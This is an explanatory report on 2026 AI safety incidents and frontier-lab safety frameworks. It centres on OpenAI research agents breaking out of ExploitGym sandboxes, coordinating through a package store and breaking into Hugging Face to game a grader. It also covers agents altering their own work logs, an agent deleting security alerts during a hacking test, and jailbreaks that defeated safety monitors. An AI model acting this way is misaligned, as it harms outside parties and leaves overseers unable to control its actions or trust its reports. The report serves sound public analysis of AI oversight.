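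Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input the proof covers, while a test checks a program only on particular inputs. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's account of its work. That is useful because Claude sometimes exaggerates what it has done. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

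But a proof covers only the property it states. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and their inputs stay within a fixed size. It doesn't show that the library gives correct answers or that other programs use it safely. A proof of this kind also wouldn't rule out the shop's database flaw, which isn't a memory error.

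Proofs about a program's code also don't protect the way it reaches users. In Cline's unauthorized release, the main program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version, so any proof about it would still have been valid. The intruder had added only an installation step, which installed OpenClaw on people's computers.

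## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had tricked them or asked them to do it, unlike at Cline, where an outsider probably tricked an AI assistant into helping with a theft.

### What OpenAI had asked the agents to do

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to use that vulnerability to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. The instructions told agents to use only the given vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they got the flag any other way, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

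To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but all of them could install software from the same internal package store.

METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

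ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. They included these by accident, unlike the deliberately unsolvable tasks in ImpossibleBench. There were 198 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. If even 30% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended, OpenAI's models had passed about 70 of those in some other way.

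### How the attack developed

On July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the package store and left a message there asking for ideas. More than 50 agents were posting within hours. By July 13, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some agents directed the others, and one coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments.

The agents reached the internet through flaws in the package store, then got into Hugging Face using login credentials that users had exposed online and flaws in how the site processes datasets. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face server on July 11, and in under 13 hours had administrator-level access to several server clusters. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for cloud accounts and the company's messaging system.

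Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR couldn't find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and launched part of the attack from there. They stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name. They attacked OpenAI too, and by July 19 had full control of one of its research clusters.

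### Who noticed, and what the companies disclosed

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of its own AI monitoring. On July 16 it reported the break-in publicly in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), though it did not yet know whose model was responsible. It also went to the police. Its staff had tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so they used the open model GLM-5.2 instead.

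OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led to a separate investigation, which found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21, eight days after the attack ended. It gave a fuller timeline at a security conference on August 5 and published its technical report on August 26.

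The known harm was limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. The agents also read private data and copied some of it into public datasets. OpenAI says its own customers weren't affected. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement doesn't explain why the agents carried out the attack.

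### Why the agents did it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause of the incident. METR found that most agents focused more on learning how the scorer worked.

The agents did this to fool a grader that didn't exist, and they spent days trying. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation with METR, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that let them work out the flag for any ExploitGym task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a grader would check the logs of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

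METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or attempts for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, since another agent's attempt could also reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI also describes the agents' concern with the scorer, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, and in both the agents wanted to pass the test.

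Some of the agents' behavior is harder to explain as the pursuit of a test score. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and several ruined their own runs to learn something useful to the others. In METR's sample, 66 of the 100 agents also wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. This behavior could look like a group accumulating power for its own sake.

The narrower explanation is more convincing. Many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose, and the information they gathered was meant to help the group pass. OpenAI thinks the tendency to collaborate carried over from training in which agents were supposed to work together. Neither investigation describes a plan that reached beyond the tests, but this is only modest evidence for the narrower explanation, because METR's agreed scope excluded whether the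 agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The agents only wanted a score, but that isn't very reassuring. They often recognized that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner from a hacked system. But over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. METR found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

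At least a fifth of the agents intended to alter the records of their own work, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. They were trying to deceive the automated grader. METR found only rare, weak signs that agents intended to deceive people, though one agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts were so long that METR left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol lied but isn't confident it would have noticed. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. For example, OpenAI had METR remove some details of how the research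 model was trained and used. Those details might have helped outsiders judge where the behavior came from.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

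These models' behavior was more excusable than that of OpenAI's models, because they had been told that their environment was simulated and didn't have to break out of anything to reach the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic still judged their behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which don't include a separate incident that UK government testers reported.

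Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions. The details differ, but since models from three other developers also entered real systems, OpenAI's training can't be the whole explanation.

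### The warnings before July

OpenAI's agents had been misusing the package store for months. On May 12, one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. By May 26, agents had used the store to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an internal team saw the messages and the internet access.

On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the store, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, fixed the flaw it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents regained internet access the next day.

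OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The agents used previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI's staff had seen both the messages and the internet access more than a month before the attack, so better communication inside the company might have prevented it.

The delay also affected the model, because OpenAI was still training it while agents had the message board and internet access, and some of its cheating earned reward. OpenAI later found that probing of off-limits systems had increased over one of the training runs that produced the model.

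### The August pause

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs on July 20 and had shut down the research model by July 25. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold.

The break-in was only one of the reasons. On August 7, OpenAI had determined that Astra, an upcoming model that took no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework required OpenAI to pause development at that level, and the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune says this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development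 over safety.

During the pause, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and network limits and extended its monitoring. Automated monitors must now cover all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

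OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment knowing what to look for, and a different kind of misbehavior might be harder to catch. The instruction to pause may matter more than the extra monitoring, because in June staff received an alert, understood much of what was happening and let the run continue.

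### The September pause and the November controls

Despite the August measures, a research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The pause was broader than the first, which had covered only reinforcement learning on models meant for release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the controls that followed the break-in. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It reviews models before moving them from research to staff use, and again before release.

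Removing live internet access is probably the most important of these changes, because the agents had twice found a way out through a service that was allowed to go online. The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, and in July nobody at OpenAI gave one until a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

### What the pauses cost, and whether competitors paused

OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, an expense that continues after a pause ends.

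The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if all progress had stopped, OpenAI would have lost less than a quarter of a doubling in time horizon, at METR's latest doubling time. The real delay could be longer for the large run that OpenAI kept on hold, and shorter elsewhere, because some research continued. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September, and it impressed users, so the August pause doesn't seem to have set the company back much against its main rival.

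Competitors don't appear to have paused in response. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presents OpenAI's August pause as a step it took before its rivals, and Anthropic, Meta and Google don't seem to have announced anything similar after their own incidents. One of them could have paused without announcing it, since OpenAI disclosed its first pause only afterwards.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and that this needn't mean a fixed delay. According to Axios, there is no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will take that time, partly because of market pressure.

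### Why tests before release come too late

Developers test a model before release mainly to decide whether the public can use it safely. The research model behind most of the attack was never going to be released, so it might never have needed a system card or a release decision. It still had tools, a lot of computing power and a path to the internet.

Testing how well a model can attack software can itself be dangerous, because the developer has to give it software to attack and turn off the safeguards that would make it refuse. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. That is good for ordinary users, but those protections were missing where the attack began. Even a 100-fold reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to find the exposed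 Hugging Face credentials and share them.

The behavior also started too early for a release test to prevent it. Agents were contacting each other and reaching the internet during training in May, before there was a finished model to evaluate. OpenAI's new reviews apply when a model moves to staff use or release. Until then, outsiders depend on the company to contain and monitor the model, and on its employees to stop a run when they see something wrong.

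## Safety frameworks that depend on what competitors do

When a company stops a training run, its rivals can catch up. Partly for this reason, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety rules that take other developers' behavior into account. A simple model from 2013 shows how competition could make companies less careful, though its assumptions only partly fit coding tools.

### A race in which caution costs speed

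*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, m. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

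Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows anyone's capability, even its own. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, d, raises its chance of winning by d/m. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team d × s × e / m. But the cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous if it wins, which costs it d/n. No team wants to change its safety once the gain equals the cost, which happens at

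s = m / (n × e)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives a higher number. A large m means that capability matters much more than corner-cutting, so teams have less reason to take risks.

When m and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if there are two teams and 0.25 if there are four. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster, along with two variations.

| Assumptions (m = 1) | Two teams | Four teams |
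|---|---|---|
| Capabilities unknown, e = 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Capabilities unknown, e = 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| Everyone knows everyone's capability, e = 1 | 67% | 80% |

The last row is probably closest to the AI industry, where companies publish benchmark scores and can try each other's products. In that case the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If it were any more careful, the second team could gain by lowering its own safety to overtake it. When e is 1, a team that leads by 0.1 has a safety level of only 0.1.

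None of these percentages is a forecast, because nobody can measure m or e for real companies. The useful results show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk. More teams, more enmity and better information about who is ahead generally increase it.

### How well the model fits coding tools

The market for coding agents has no single winner. Several companies make money at once, customers pay month by month, and a company that loses customers with one release can win them back with the next. Falling behind does a company much less harm than it does in the model, so the pressure to cut corners should be weaker.

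That argument fails if a lead in coding grows by itself. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI systems to improve AI systems. If the company with the best coding agent also develops the next AI model fastest, a rival a few months behind might never catch up, and competition would look much more like the race model.

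The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, but some help sell the product. For example, Anthropic says its auto mode blocks dangerous commands and also makes business customers more productive.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses markets, liability and regulation as ordinary pressures on companies to be careful. Each works against only some of the failures in coding agents.

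Customers may switch products over failures they notice, such as an agent deleting their database, and Railway changed its API soon after the PocketOS deletion. But customers can't see how a company trains its models, and they have little reason to leave over harm to others. The July break-in harmed Hugging Face and people who stored data there, while OpenAI says its own customers weren't affected.

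Liability could fill that gap by making developers pay for harm to outsiders. But it works poorly when several companies share the blame, as they did at PocketOS, or when the damage is more than a company could pay for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That sum is many times Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. A company that could not pay for such a disaster has less financial reason to prevent it than the size of the damage would suggest.

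Regulation can bind every competitor at once. Suppose a law required a safety level of 0.9 in the two-team example with unknown capabilities. Each team would still win half the time, but the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%, and each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. Without the law, a team that chose 0.9 while its rival stayed at 0.5 would win only 18% of the time.

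Some regulation already exists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The framework's risk procedures apply to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Laws proposed later in 2026 would go further.

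Competition law may discourage companies from solving the problem themselves. Lawfare describes AI companies' fear that an agreement with competitors, even one about safety, could lead to an antitrust investigation. Askell and colleagues suggest an easier first step, correcting mistaken beliefs. Companies may believe their interests conflict more than they do, or care too much about who gains more when all of them could gain. In the race model, correcting those beliefs would lower e.

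AI labs' behavior in 2026 doesn't fit the simplest version of the model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July a growing view among AI leaders that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI then slowed down alone in August. That month, according to Axios, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

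OpenAI's two-week pause is good evidence that a company can tolerate a short delay its rivals don't share. It is weaker evidence about longer delays, partly because OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to stop. Its agents had just broken into another company, and its own rules called for a halt.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The framework versions below appear to be the latest published. All three set thresholds for help with biological weapons and for AI that does AI research, but only OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's set one for cyberattacks. The table gives each company's highest threshold for AI research, the capability most relevant to coding agents.

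| Company | Version | Highest threshold for AI research | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2, April 15, 2025 | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
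| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | AI can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | An internal governance body |

OpenAI has the oldest safety framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the document dates from December 2023. In August, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, but it still used the framework on September 1, when it rated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

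The replacement seems unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argues that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify these practices. The controls OpenAI described in November are therefore current practice, but there is no sign yet of a new framework that would commit the company to keeping them.

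The three companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. At its Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model, but not before internal use or further development. For AI that can do AI research, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use. Anthropic now promises to stop at a given threshold only if certain facts about its competitors hold.

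These frameworks depend on the company estimating its model's abilities correctly. OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of the companies, recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable, let outsiders enforce them, and end its leaders' power to overrule the internal group that recommends safeguards.

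### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

The clause of OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that attracted most attention in April 2025 says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger in the world had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

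Suppose a competitor releases a coding agent that can break into well-protected systems, with filters that any attacker can get around. OpenAI has a similar agent with strict filters, which also block some legitimate security work. Attackers would use the competitor's product, so OpenAI's filters would inconvenience honest customers and prevent few attacks. The clause would let OpenAI relax its filters somewhat.

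Fortune (2025) contrasts this with the earlier framework, under which OpenAI would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Experts disagreed about the new version. Several praised OpenAI for publishing it at all and noted improvements.

The conditions, particularly the public announcement, are stricter than some criticism of the clause implies. Their weakness is that OpenAI decides whether they are met. It would have to compare its safeguards with those of a competitor that may keep the details secret, when it would benefit from concluding that the competitor's safeguards were weaker.

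### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its safety policy not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger that required the company to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Anthropic (2026) presented the third version of the policy as a way to keep what had worked and improve the rest. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but didn't lower any safeguard it already had.

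Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An Anthropic executive told Time, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

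Three commitments now depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of safety, and delay if necessary.
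- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic said in October it "may imminently meet". If it did, the first commitment would almost certainly not apply. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were only a few points apart on several coding benchmarks in the autumn, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no rival was close. The second commitment would require strong evidence that all such competitors could contain the risk, which would be hard to establish for OpenAI after July.

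Anthropic could reach its most serious threshold without having promised to delay, because the commitments don't cover a close race in which some competitor is careless. The race model predicts the least caution in that same situation. The first commitment resembles the model's result that a leading team can be as careful as its lead allows.

Anthropic would still have to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, and get an outside review if a report on such a model has significant redactions. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks other developers already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. These rules make a decision to continue more visible but don't prevent it.

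### Google DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats other companies' models as an ordinary consideration in deciding whether a release is safe enough, with no separate clause for emergencies. It states that if similar public models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This consideration applies to misuse, such as help with cyberattacks. The corresponding list of considerations for models that might speed up AI research or act against their developers' wishes doesn't mention competitors' models.

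Google DeepMind's security recommendations depend partly on what other developers do. It recommends a level of protection against theft for each threshold, but it can accept less if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. At its highest threshold for AI research, it recommends very strong security and stresses that the whole field must adopt it. It argues that securing one model achieves little if thieves can steal an equivalent one elsewhere.

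The argument is reasonable for theft, but the framework has fewer checks than OpenAI's clause. It doesn't require Google DeepMind to announce that a competitor's weak safeguards influenced a decision, or to keep stronger safeguards against misuse than that competitor. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new version an improvement overall but finds its governance section thin and its accountability to outsiders limited.

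### Why conditional promises can weaken together

All three companies are right that a safeguard prevents less harm when someone else sells the same capability without it, but the harm adds up if every company reasons this way. Suppose one careless developer's agent leads to 100 serious attacks a year, and each of five other companies would add 10 more by relaxing its own safeguards. If all five do so, they add 50 attacks a year, even though each can truthfully say that it adds little to the existing problem. Each relaxation also raises the total, which makes the next one look smaller by comparison.

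OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the rival, which limits how far it can lower its own safeguards. But that limit is only as high as the safeguards of the least careful developer. Armstrong and colleagues describe how a race could reach a dangerous equilibrium in much the same way, with each team reducing its safety a little in response to the others.

Conditional promises can also make companies more cautious, as Anthropic's second and third commitments are meant to do. For this to happen, a company needs reliable evidence that its competitors are careful. Such evidence is scarce because companies redact their risk reports and keep security details private, whereas a competitor's incident is usually public. The clauses that permit less caution will therefore probably be easier to satisfy than the ones that require more.

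The race model also gives some support to unconditional promises. Armstrong and colleagues have all teams choose at once, but their setup can also be used to work out what happens if one team commits in advance. Suppose one team credibly commits to complete safety in the earlier two-team case, with capabilities unknown and m and e at 1. The other team's best choice is then a safety level of about 0.82, at which it wins two thirds of the time. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, and even the committed team's payoff rises, from 0.25 to 0.33.

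With four teams, the result is much closer to Anthropic's view. The other three would keep racing each other, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 67%, and the committed team would almost never win. Because the risk still falls, Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe depends on the value of a careful company's research and political influence while it remains at the front, which the model omits. That value may be large, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that it is.

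A commitment influences competitors only if they believe it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change to the policy mainly as a question of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. GovAI describes its first reaction to the change as "rather negative". Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change but wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, argues that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that aspirational goals work better.

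Karnofsky may be right that the old promises were badly designed, but competitors, employees and governments now have reason to discount the new ones. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can propose further changes, and the board can approve them after consulting the trust. The company changed the policy four times between April and July 2026, mostly in small ways.

### Whether any company has used its clause

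OpenAI doesn't appear to have used its clause. It would have had to announce the adjustment, and no announcement is known. When it rated Astra Critical in September, it said the model required stronger safeguards, whereas the clause permits weaker ones. The framework's unconditional rule to halt at that level did affect OpenAI's plans in 2026, and it applied even though competitors hadn't stopped.

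In its July policy, Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones push ahead, "has not yet arisen". In August, according to Axios, it pointed to its own safeguards to defend continuing rather than pausing. If Anthropic later relies on competitors' behavior to justify a decision, its Risk Report must explain how the comparison affected that decision, so outsiders should be able to see this unless Anthropic redacts the explanation.

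Outsiders have no comparable way to find out whether Google DeepMind has counted a competitor's weak safeguards in favor of a release. It could have done so for any release since April without disclosing it.

Competition affected Anthropic's rules before any clause was triggered. The company gave up its promise to pause because of something it expected competitors to do but that, by its own account, they hadn't yet done. OpenAI has since called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, which is close to the reason Anthropic gave in February.

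## Three release decisions: GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

A company under pressure from competitors can become less careful without a special clause, by testing a model for less time. Three releases from 2026 are worth checking for this because each model had known risks and came out close to a rival's launch.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
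| Date | February 5 | April | Outside tests in June, wider use by July |
| Nearby rival releases | Claude Opus 4.6, the same day | GPT-5.5, the same month | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July |
| Main known risk | Hacking | Hacking | Exceeding instructions, cheating |
| First users | Any logged-in Codex user | Selected organizations | A limited group |

### GPT-5.3-Codex and its cybersecurity rating

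GPT-5.3-Codex was part of OpenAI's effort to regain the lead in coding, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). On the day of release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A model is rated "high" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by breaking into reasonably well-defended systems without human help.

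OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence of this ability but couldn't rule it out. The model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. It did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on two of them, but on the third, a set of 15 attacks on simulated networks, it succeeded at 80%, compared with 53% for its predecessor. An attack counted as a success if it worked at least once in 16 attempts.

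In one of these attacks, the agent set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. The agent then found a key in a log, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and took the data it was after. OpenAI had left that route open unintentionally, and after the company closed it, the model kept trying similar tricks without success.

The security company Irregular tested a nearly final version and got less dramatic results. The model beat GPT-5.2-Codex at network attacks, 86% to 68%, but was roughly level with it at finding vulnerabilities and evading detection. It solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High rating "a conservative deployment posture". OpenAI could probably have defended a lower rating, so it doesn't seem to have been rushing on this point.

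### What OpenAI knew about the safeguards

OpenAI gave the model to everyone who logged in and watched for misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. People who often use the riskier security functions must verify their identity.

On deliberately hard examples, the main monitor caught 77.8% of risky prompts and 88.8% of risky responses. Only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses it flagged were actually risky.

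OpenAI also had people attack the monitor for 3,526 hours. They spent 1,375 of those hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get forbidden answers to a whole range of requests, and found six that worked completely. In the other 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. They did this testing in December and January with GPT-5.2 models, and OpenAI assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex would behave much the same.

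Two government bodies had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. The UK AI Security Institute spent about 10 hours manually writing a single message that defeated the safeguards on 77.8% of its test requests, with up to 200 tries per request. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the model to find new bugs in real software.

OpenAI judged that the six jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release, arguing that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that account monitoring could still catch anyone who used one. That may have been right, but a rival's launch could influence this sort of judgement, and the card doesn't show when OpenAI made it.

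### The Midas Project's allegation and SB 53

Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. The accusation mattered legally because California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) had taken effect in January 2026.

California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties. Nolan explains that developers must also follow their frameworks, which have to cover risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and must not make misleading statements about whether they comply.

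The law largely lets companies choose their own safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described its requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company can therefore break the law by failing to follow its own plan, though this is harder to do when the plan is vague.

The disputed promise concerned safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required these for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have it. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and included a note in the system card, published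 on the day of release, to explain what the wording had meant. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks. OpenAI wrote in the same card that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. But Irregular found the model weak at long-horizon planning.

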